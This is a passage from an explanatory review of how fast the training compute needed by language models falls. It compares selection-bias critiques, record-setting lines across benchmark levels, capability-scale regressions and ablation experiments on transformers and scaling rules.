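To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. The true β was set to 0.37, and data efficiency improved by 45% a year in logarithmic terms, about half the published rate. Whitfill drew ε at random, with a standard deviation equal to half the average efficiency gain in the sample, and ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between ε and dataset size. The estimated rate of progress was 16.5% a year, instead of 45%, when the correlation was 0.5,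 and 93% when it was −0.5.

A true halving time of 18 months appeared as 50 months or 9 months. The 9-month figure is close to what the published coefficients imply for data, so this kind of selection could produce the published result even if progress were half as fast. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

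### Could the estimate be nine times too high?

Whitfill also suggests judging which error is more likely by comparing β with estimates from experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed, so developers' choices can't distort it. Hoffmann and colleagues ran such experiments and put β at about 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed them in 2024 and got about 0.37, the value Whitfill uses. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, β is only about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is β_year/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.28 would divide the rate by about seven, and replacing it with 0.37 would divide it by about nine.

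This factor applies to the exponential rate, not to the annual factor. If it held for the whole estimate, the halving time would lengthen from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the compute needed would fall by only about 1.1× a year. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection.

Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that the scale of their models explained it. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, the Chinchilla law has a similar slope to an older law by Kaplan and colleagues, which has much smaller exponents. The two laws were therefore hard to tell apart with this data, and the fit ended up close to the older one.

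Setting irreducible loss to zero may also have made the estimated exponents smaller. If only a quarter of the total loss can fall, an exponent of 0.37 on that quarter looks like an exponent of about 0.09 on the total. But this would shrink β_year in the same proportion, so the ratio and the halving time would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because a version of the model that included irreducible loss produced similar exponents. That was a weak test, though, because that version estimated irreducible loss to be close to zero for the Wikipedia texts.

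Whitfill's derivation also suggests that selection can't explain the whole gap. The ninefold figure corrects only β, but selection distorts β_year too. For a true β of 0.37 to appear as 0.04, k must be about −0.89. With this k and the fitted rate of 0.9, the formula gives a positive true rate only if training sets grew by less than about 12% a year. They almost certainly grew faster, in which case the formula implies that methods got worse over time, which isn't credible. The calculation ignores parameters, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that selection alone is unlikely to have caused a ninefold overstatement, though a smaller one is quite possible.

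In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely accepted the criticism and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho agreed that developers clearly differ in the quality of their algorithms and data, and added that Whitfill had also found a bug in the original code, which made little difference to the results. Ho still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold each year, partly because different methods all give fast rates of progress. For example, a later statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

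Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that used about the same training compute and scores much higher on MMLU. The comparison implies 2× to 5× a year. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but that estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 fit left out.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it appears, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to build. Several estimates could therefore be wrong in the same direction. The gpt-oss-20b comparison has a different weakness, because some of newer models' lead on MMLU comes from training on similar questions.

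### How much developers differ

Selection matters only if developers' methods differ substantially within the same year, and there is now direct evidence that their efficiency does. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and excluded reasoning models. With y as the score, adjusted for guessing, and C as training compute, their formula is

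ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side of the equation converts a score between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale. Dividing an effect on this scale by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For example, an effect of 0.79 is equivalent to using ten times as much compute.

On this measure, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for release period. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). The differences that Ho and colleagues' formula ignores can therefore exceed the gain from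 more than a year of shared progress.

These factors don't reflect algorithms alone. A developer can score well for its compute because it has better data, learns from a stronger model or trains for the kind of questions in the benchmark. In Whitfill's argument, though, any of these counts as an unobserved difference in efficiency.

The direction of the bias remains unclear. Developers of smaller models seemed somewhat more efficient, which would make estimates like the eight-month figure too high, but the relationship was not statistically significant. But every major developer appeared more efficient than the group of developers that used the least compute, which would make the estimates too low, although for some the difference could be due to chance.

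Including developer effects removes only the lasting differences between companies. If a company gives the most compute to its best training methods, the large differences between its own models will still distort the estimated effect of compute. GPT-4.5 shows the opposite pattern. It had the top score in the sample and used far more compute than earlier leaders, but it was relatively inefficient by OpenAI's standards. However, its training compute is an outside estimate.

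The regression by Mertens and colleagues also shows how unstable a time trend can be. The estimated gain between the midpoints of the first and last periods is 7.5×, or about 3.5× a year, which is close to the familiar figure. But the estimated gain was already 7.8× by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024), with no further progress after that.

The result also depends on which models are included. The table below shows the gains implied by the published coefficients for all models and for those from the ten major developers alone.

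| Sample | Effect of ten times more compute | Shared progress, first to last period |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, 61 models with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, 61 models with more compute | 0.47 | 51× |

The gains of 2.2× and 1.7× are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The estimates for the two halves of the major developers' sample differ by a factor of 30, and much of this gap comes from differences in the estimated effect of compute. When that effect is smaller, it takes more algorithmic progress to explain the same scores, as with a lower β in the one-variable case.

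Mertens and colleagues' finding about the best models is more stable. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which is within the range that Ho and colleagues found using earlier models and a different measure. Scaling remained the main source of improvement at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues removed the models whose compute was most uncertain.

### Ways to reduce the bias

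Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers can assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, so that better methods aren't systematically paired with more or less compute. Or they can look for what economists call an instrument, something that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting the quality of its methods. A delayed delivery of chips might qualify, if the developer didn't respond by working harder on efficiency.

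Another approach is to estimate the effect of compute only from models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, uses these families of models to estimate how much capability rises with compute. It then subtracts that effect from every model's capability and treats the rest as the quality of the model's algorithms and data. Because the recipe stays the same within a family, differences between developers can't distort the estimated effect of compute in the way Whitfill describes.

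Epoch AI's main result was 6× a year, with values from 2× to 50× depending on the family. When Ho and colleagues followed only the models with the highest estimated quality at each date, they got around 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. Following only these models is risky because a model whose compute someone has underestimated will look unusually efficient and is more likely to set a record.

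## Tracing the least compute used by recent models

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to look up how much compute developers used. An analyst picks a score, lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Suppose the first model to score 40 on some test used 10²⁵ FLOP, another used 4 × 10²⁴ six months later, and a third used 10²⁴ a year after the first. On the fitted line, compute falls by a factor of 10 a year. The fit would exclude a model that scored 40 with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after nine months, because an earlier model had used less.

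This method doesn't need a scaling law or assume that all developers are equally good. But each line depends on a handful of models, the ones whose compute looks unusually low.

### Twelve lines from 2023 to 2025

Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a level at every fifth point from 5 to 65. Only one model set a record at 65, too few to fit a line, so twelve levels have one.

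| Score reached | First model on the line | Models on the line | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
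| 50 | August 2025 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | August 2025 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | August 2025 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

The weights are Scher's judgement of how much to trust each line. Scher was right to average the slopes in orders of magnitude, because averaging the annual factors would give about 3,600×, nearly all of it from one row. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, and the median slope is 1.21, or 16×.

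Most of the difference between 57× and 16× comes from the level at 45. Without that row, the weighted mean would be about 25×.

The line at 45 starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less. A week of research is very unlikely to have made training an order of magnitude more efficient. The whole line falls by a factor of about 330 in less than seven months, which is equivalent to 30,000× a year. Grok 3 is only part of the reason the line is so steep. Without it, the slope is still about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or more than 3,000×.

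The same arithmetic gives even stranger results for pairs of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around five times less training compute. Ho and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a careless analyst could read this as a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold. Most of the fivefold gap surely reflects a difference between the two companies that existed before either model came out.

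### How fragile the lines are

Scher checked the lines by removing one record-setting model at a time and refitting. At a score of 15, the annual factor stayed between 8× and 13×. At a score of 10, where only three models are on the line, it ranged from 1.15× to about 10 million×. Removing two very large models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, from the whole analysis lowered the weighted mean to 44× but left the median at 16×, so the median is the better summary of this data.

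Errors in the compute figures are a more serious problem. Underestimating a model's compute can make it look like a new record for the least compute used, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach a capability level. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of wrong entries for a couple of small models, which Scher then corrected by hand.

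Lines can also fall without any progress in methods. Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If methods stood still but the compute used by models reaching a given score varied by about that much, in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest figure among the first ten models would typically be about a ninth of the first model's. Another ten models would lower the record by only a further factor of 1.6. This scatter therefore exaggerates the rate of decline much more for a short line than for a long one, and most of Scher's lines above a score of 20 cover less than a year.

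Missing models also distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it had no usable compute estimate, so the line at 45 starts with Grok 3 and is steeper as a result. Some closed models may also have set later records that nobody outside the company can see, which would make the lines less steep. At the low levels, GPT-4 is the first model on four lines. It scored 21.5, so a later model could be far worse and still count as matching it on the line at 5. This matters little, since leaving out the levels at 5, 10 and 15 would raise the weighted mean.

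As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on most tests. Training compute fell elevenfold, a rate of about 46× a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers and wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, so extra compute at inference offset some of the saving in training. However, the two base models, before any training in reasoning, were also about equally capable. The pair is good evidence that catch-up can be very fast, although Scher picked it partly because both models were already near the record for efficiency.

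### Three estimates on one capability scale

Ho and colleagues had used a similar method a few weeks earlier, but only as a check. Their main approach relates a model's capability C, on their combined benchmark scale, to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with log F lower by Δb/k. The annual factor is therefore

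e^(Δb/k)

Estimates of k from Meta's three Llama families averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Since k divides the exponent, a small change in it has a large effect:

| How the researchers estimated k | k | Yearly rise in b | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
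| Llama 2 family only | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 family only | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |
| All models, ignoring release dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |
| All models, with a time trend | about 0.12 (implied) | 0.37 | 20× |

The last row is their second approach, an ordinary least-squares regression of capability on both compute and release date. It gives 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. The estimate in the row above leaves out release dates, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute, which makes k too high and estimated progress too slow. Adding a time trend removes that error, but compute and methods improved together over these years, so the data do little to separate their effects. Selection bias, which Whitfill described for the eight-month study, can also affect this estimate. The family approach avoids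 both problems, but its k comes from only twelve models, and Ho and colleagues distrust the value from Llama 3.1 without knowing what is wrong with it.

In their third approach, the direct one, they sorted models into overlapping bands of capability 0.3 units wide and fitted a line to the record-setting models in each band. The ten bands gave annual factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400, with a median of 10×. The two highest factors came from neighbouring bands that overlap for most of their width, so they may well reflect the same few models. The bands are also wide enough that, at the average k, a model at the bottom of a band needs about a sixth of the compute of one at the top, even if both developers use the same methods.

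Ho and colleagues call this direct method "quite unreliable" and put it in an appendix. Scher objects that it uses more data than their main approach, which depends on those twelve Llama models. That is a fair criticism of the main approach, but the direct method is still hard to trust because its estimates vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter, such as where a band begins.

### Task length instead of test scores

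Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced benchmark scores with the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute grows by 1%, then

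growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

and therefore

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (growth of horizon)/γ − growth of training compute

with all growth rates in natural logarithms. They estimated γ at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 1.19 a year. Dividing by γ gives about 2.6. If training compute grew about 3.9× a year, or 1.35 in logarithms, the remainder is close to their published result of 1.265.

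That is 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Anson Ho rounds the estimate to 3× and the interval to 2× to 40×. The top of the interval is so high because the result is the difference between two large numbers, one of which depends on γ. If γ were 0.35 instead of 0.45, the same calculation would give nearly 8× a year. The gains in the data level off slightly at the top, which is some reason to think that γ is lower for the largest models and that progress is therefore faster.

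The estimate's one advantage over the eight-month study is that the horizon reflects improvements from post-training. Its weaknesses are that γ comes from two model families and that METR's direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than usual.

Anson Ho compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, released five years earlier, and estimated that the compute needed fell by 2× to 5× a year, or very roughly 30× to 3,000× in total. Ho used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to work out how much extra compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match the newer model. A lucky release date hardly affects the estimate over such a long period, but the comparison still relies on a single pair of models.

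### Tuning to the benchmarks

Training on test-like questions can inflate any estimate based on benchmark scores, including the comparison with GPT-3. Later developers know which tests people will look at. The Artificial Analysis index puts old models at a further disadvantage because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that almost nobody trained for in 2023. Scher's defence is that people care about the tasks they use AI for now. This is reasonable if the question is how little compute someone would need to train a model for today's uses, but the estimate then partly measures a change in what developers were aiming for.

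Ho and colleagues tested for tuning by splitting recent benchmarks into those on which a leading developer had published a score and those on which none had. Models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They regard it as small, but at the average k it is equivalent to doubling a model's training compute. The gap would bias a trend only if it grew over time, which the test doesn't measure. Tuning probably makes the estimates somewhat too high, but there is no sign that it accounts for most of a tenfold rate.

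### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher claims 60× only for catch-up. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods raise the best attainable capability for a given growth in compute. Measuring it properly would mean training a model with, for example, 2023 methods and 2025 compute, and seeing how far it fell short of the best 2025 models. Nobody spends that much on outdated methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

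The rate of catch-up also depends on how efficiently the first developer reached the new level. If it used brute force, as seems to have happened with Grok 3, others have more waste to remove. A forum exchange titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* contains an extreme example of an efficient leader. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matched the HellaSwag benchmark scores of two open model families from 2023 with roughly ten times less compute. A line that began with Gopher would show no progress from those later models, because two years of published research hadn't closed the gap. A reply in the exchange suggests that Gopher's advantage may have been its data, which included about 20 times as much text from books. Reporting separate catch-up rates for efficient and inefficient leaders would be more informative than averaging them.

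Progress is occasionally visible at the frontier itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperforms it. The two models are 0.56 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, which corresponds to a 28-fold increase in compute at the average k, and OpenAI released them less than six months apart. But GPT-5 reasons at length and GPT-4.5 doesn't, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, so calculating an annual rate from this pair would be as misleading as calculating one from GPT-5 and Grok 4.

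Ho and colleagues also measured how much capability rose among models with about the same training compute, which is closer to what matters at the frontier. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, equivalent to about 11×. Results at individual compute levels ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, so the median only weakly supports a figure near 10×.

A catch-up rate of 60× a year can hardly last long. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Three years at 60× would reduce the compute needed to match it to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a seventh of what it takes to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Three years at 10× would reduce it to 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is conceivable.

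### Whether progress sped up after 2023

The study that estimated an eight-month halving time covers 2012 to 2023 and implies that the compute needed falls roughly 3× a year. Scher uses data starting in 2023 and concludes that they are inconsistent with that rate. Either progress became faster or the two methods measure different things.

Capabilities at the frontier did rise faster. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after it. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern on its own version of the scale. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

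If capability growth doubled, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year would much more than double. If training compute grew 5× a year throughout, it contributed about 0.27 units a year at the average k. That leaves 0.08 units a year for better methods before the break, or a factor of 1.6×, and 0.42 units after it, or about 12×. Anson Ho notes that capabilities recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. If training compute didn't grow at all after the break, better methods would have to account for all 0.69 units, and the factor would be 60×.

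These figures are weak evidence. The procedure that found the break also detects breaks in 38% of simulated datasets that contain none, and the break in the real data fell just short of the researchers' threshold. Developers also used more compute for post-training over this period, which most estimates leave out.

A change of method could explain the whole difference without any speed-up. Ho and colleagues got annual factors from 2.7× to 20× from the same scores and compute figures by changing only how they estimated k. Scher's study differs from the eight-month study in more ways than that, because it uses benchmarks instead of loss, includes gains from post-training, and follows record-setters instead of fitting all models. Within Scher's own results, the lines at 15 and 20, which start in 2023, give 9× to 11×, and those from 30 to 40, which start around the beginning of 2025, give 16×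 to 26×. A speed-up would produce this pattern, but shorter lines also tend to be steeper.

Some acceleration seems likely, given how much reasoning training improved scores. The size of the acceleration is unknown because nobody has applied one reliable method to both periods. Anson Ho thinks it "possible that progress has sped up in recent years".

### A best guess of 10×, and the models of 2026

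Scher's overall guess for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. This is well below the headline figure because Scher also took earlier research into account. Anson Ho's best guess is somewhat lower, at 10×, with an interval of 2× to 50×.

Ho based the 10× on several kinds of evidence rather than a formula. A table in Ho's February 2026 essay compares the eight-month study, Scher's result, the three approaches on the capability scale and the time-horizon estimate, all of which have central values of 3× or more. The table also includes a few figures for post-training, such as a one-time gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. Ho also cites the agreement between methods, Amodei's estimate and the comparison with GPT-3. Ho is only slightly more sceptical because of tuning to benchmarks.

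The approaches in the table overlap. Scher, Ho and colleagues, and Whitfill and colleagues all rely on Epoch AI's compute figures, and the last two both use the Llama 3.1 family to estimate the effect of compute. Ho doubts the figure of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. Better data might explain much of that gain, as might improvements that grow with scale, but Ho isn't convinced that these are enough to explain it. An interval from 2× to 50× fairly reflects this evidence, and the central value of 10× is much less certain than the claim that the rate is above 2×.

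Newer models have so far done little to narrow the range of estimates. Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress, which runs to September 2026, has no estimate of the annual rate later than Ho's. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still took its range from the eight-month study, Scher, and Ho. In October, Tadepalli called for better data on efficiency in frontier models.

One large study does include models from 2026, and it suggests slower progress. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They fitted this upper boundary to earlier generations and checked how well it held for later ones. It held to within 2% on four of six benchmarks, and it kept advancing only in mathematical reasoning. If compute requirements had fallen 10× a year on all six, many later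 models should have scored above the boundary. However, the test measures the share of models below the boundary, so a few exceptional models would barely affect the result, and those are the models on Scher's lines. The two results are compatible if a few developers improve quickly while most models stay within the old limits.

Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to score 65 on the index would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. That is 20 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used to score 65.9. A critic who considered the method unreliable still made a similar prediction of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 13 times less. The deadline has passed, but scoring the prediction requires compute estimates for the 2026 models and their results on the 2025 version of the index, whose mix of benchmarks Scher expected to change.

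## Running experiments and choosing a reference model

The estimates so far rely on models that developers chose to build, which makes it hard to separate better methods from more compute. An experimenter can separate them by training an old design and a new one on the same text and comparing the compute each needs. The most ambitious attempt for language models is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in November 2026. They looked for inventions that could account for the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their time trend. The revision roughly halved one of the main results. The figures below come from the revised version unless marked as coming from the first.

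### Putting old parts back

The old design in these experiments is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that most language models used before 2017. It stores information about earlier text in a fixed-size memory, and learned gates control what it stores and overwrites. A transformer avoids this limit because each token can draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. Researchers have also changed many smaller parts of the transformer since 2017, such as the way it represents word order.

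Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, swapped one part at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling of internal values) before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
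| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09× |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst | under 1.05× |

The gains also don't multiply. If they did, all the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, would save 21.7×. The measured difference between an LSTM and a modern transformer was only 7.9× (6.3× in the first version). Byrnes plausibly suggests that the old parts worked well together, as did the new ones, so replacing one part of a matched set does more harm than that part's share of the overall difference. Combining gains from separate papers raises the same problem, since each paper usually tests its own invention against an otherwise fixed baseline.

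Three kinds of improvement were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took rough figures from other work: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, while a "dense" model uses all its parameters. Multiplying the three figures together and then by 7.9 gives about 76×, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

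Even 76× may be too high. Byrnes thinks the tokenizer figure comes from an unrealistic comparison, in which one tokenizer was built only from English text and then used on many languages. GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer and a recent one differed by 0% to 15% in how compactly they encode text.

### A lead that grows with compute

These comparisons all used tiny amounts of compute, and an invention that gave an 8× gain there might give a much larger one in a large model. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs, transformers and LSTMs, at eight sizes. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. Both learned from the same collection of web text and got the same amount of learning-rate tuning. The researchers then fitted a power law to the lowest loss each design reached with each amount of compute.

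They put the irreducible loss at 1.9, subtracted it, and fitted the power law only to the rest, which training can remove. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a remaining loss of 3.4 (5.3 raw), and 29 times less at a remaining loss of 2.5 (4.4 raw). The figures in the first version were 6.3 and 26 times.

The difference comes from the fitted exponents, which are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies the compute an LSTM needs by (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, and the compute a transformer needs by about 27. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of 3.6, from 7.9× to nearly 29×.

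The smaller changes had no similar effect. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with the normalization, word-order encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule of earlier years, and its loss fell at almost the same rate as a modern transformer's. Transformers trained with SGD also improved about as fast as those trained with AdamW, though they were less stable. The researchers didn't test every change separately at different scales, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

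### The gain as a function of compute

If the gain depends on compute, a single number can't describe it. Let f(C) be the gain when the older method uses compute C. It is C divided by C′, the compute with which the newer method reaches the same loss. Suppose the removable loss follows a power law for both methods:

older: L = A × C^(−α)

newer: L = A′ × C′^(−α′)

Setting the two losses equal and solving for C′ gives

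C′ = (A′/A)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′)

and dividing C by this gives

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

The first factor is a constant, so f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/α′). If α and α′ are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If α′ is larger than α, the gain keeps growing as compute increases.

For example, if α is 0.08 and α′ is 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.2. If C grows 4.1× a year, f grows by a factor of 4.1^0.2, or 1.33. An analyst who compared the two methods each year would report that the newer one's advantage was growing 33% a year, although nobody had invented anything after the first year.

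For the same two curves, the gain's growth rate depends on whether we track the older model's compute, C, or the newer model's, C′. A developer chooses C′. Written in terms of C′, the gain is proportional to C′^(α′/α − 1), which in the example is C′^0.25. If C′ grows 4.1× a year, the gain grows by 42% a year, compared with 33% if C grows at that rate.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. They estimated that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens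 as C^0.27, where C is training compute.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found in their work on the Chinchilla law that model size and training data should grow about equally. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, parameters left out of the count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

The difference is large by 2023 standards. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law, with the constants Gundlach and colleagues use, gives an optimum of about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Most of the avoidable loss in the Kaplan model comes from too little data.

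To find the gain, the researchers assumed that the Chinchilla law is true, calculated the loss of a model built to Kaplan's rule, and asked how much compute a well-balanced model would need to match it. Their formula gives the following results:

| Compute used under Kaplan's rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× |
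| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge on either side, so this gain doesn't follow a power law. Ho and colleagues had made a similar calculation and got 2× to 4× for the largest models of their time. The table also helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. As Byrnes notes, the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

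### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues used these pieces to estimate the total gain over an LSTM at the compute frontier of 2023. They took the frontier, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, from Epoch AI's trend for notable models, so it is well below the largest training runs of that year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule contributes 352×, rebalancing contributes 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. In the first version of the paper, the switch to transformers contributed 725× and the total was 6,930×.

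Because gains multiply, the researchers compare contributions on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes together give about 1,300×, which on that scale is 88% of the 3,360× total. On this account, nearly all the progress came from one new design and one corrected mistake, and both became more valuable as compute grew. Progress of this kind can produce as smooth a trend as a steady flow of inventions, although the process is very different.

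The reconstruction falls short of 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5. Better data and many small, untested improvements could each explain part of that gap.

The two totals cover different periods, so their annual rates have to be compared over matching dates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assigns the 22,000× to 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in their data with known training compute was from 2014. Over those nine years, 22,000× is 3.0× a year. The reconstructed total of 3,360× is 2.1× a year over eleven years, but 2.5× over nine. Starting in 2014 barely changes that total, because the reconstruction begins with an LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and its first big jump comes with the transformer in 2017. Over matching dates, the annual rates are fairly close, with the compute needed halving about every 9 months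 in the reconstruction and every 7½ months in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

The agreement holds only at the frontier. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the first version's figures to compare two cases between 2017 and 2025. With compute growing as it actually did, the gain over an LSTM reached 21,400×, so efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, the gain was 155×, a doubling time of about 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× came from the switch to transformers, so a developer who already had a transformer and never used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP would have seen very little progress.

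Ho and colleagues had warned that their extrapolation neglected scale dependence, but their formula for the value of the transformer allowed for almost none. They assumed that a transformer lowers the removable loss by the same percentage at every scale, and they estimated that percentage at 4.6%. Their 7.2× gain for the transformer applies at 10²⁵ FLOP and falls only to 6.6× at 10²² FLOP, where the experiments imply a gain of several hundred times.

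### The same models against two references

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in their compute, which grows each year in line with the frontier. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as dense transformers, with no annual improvement.

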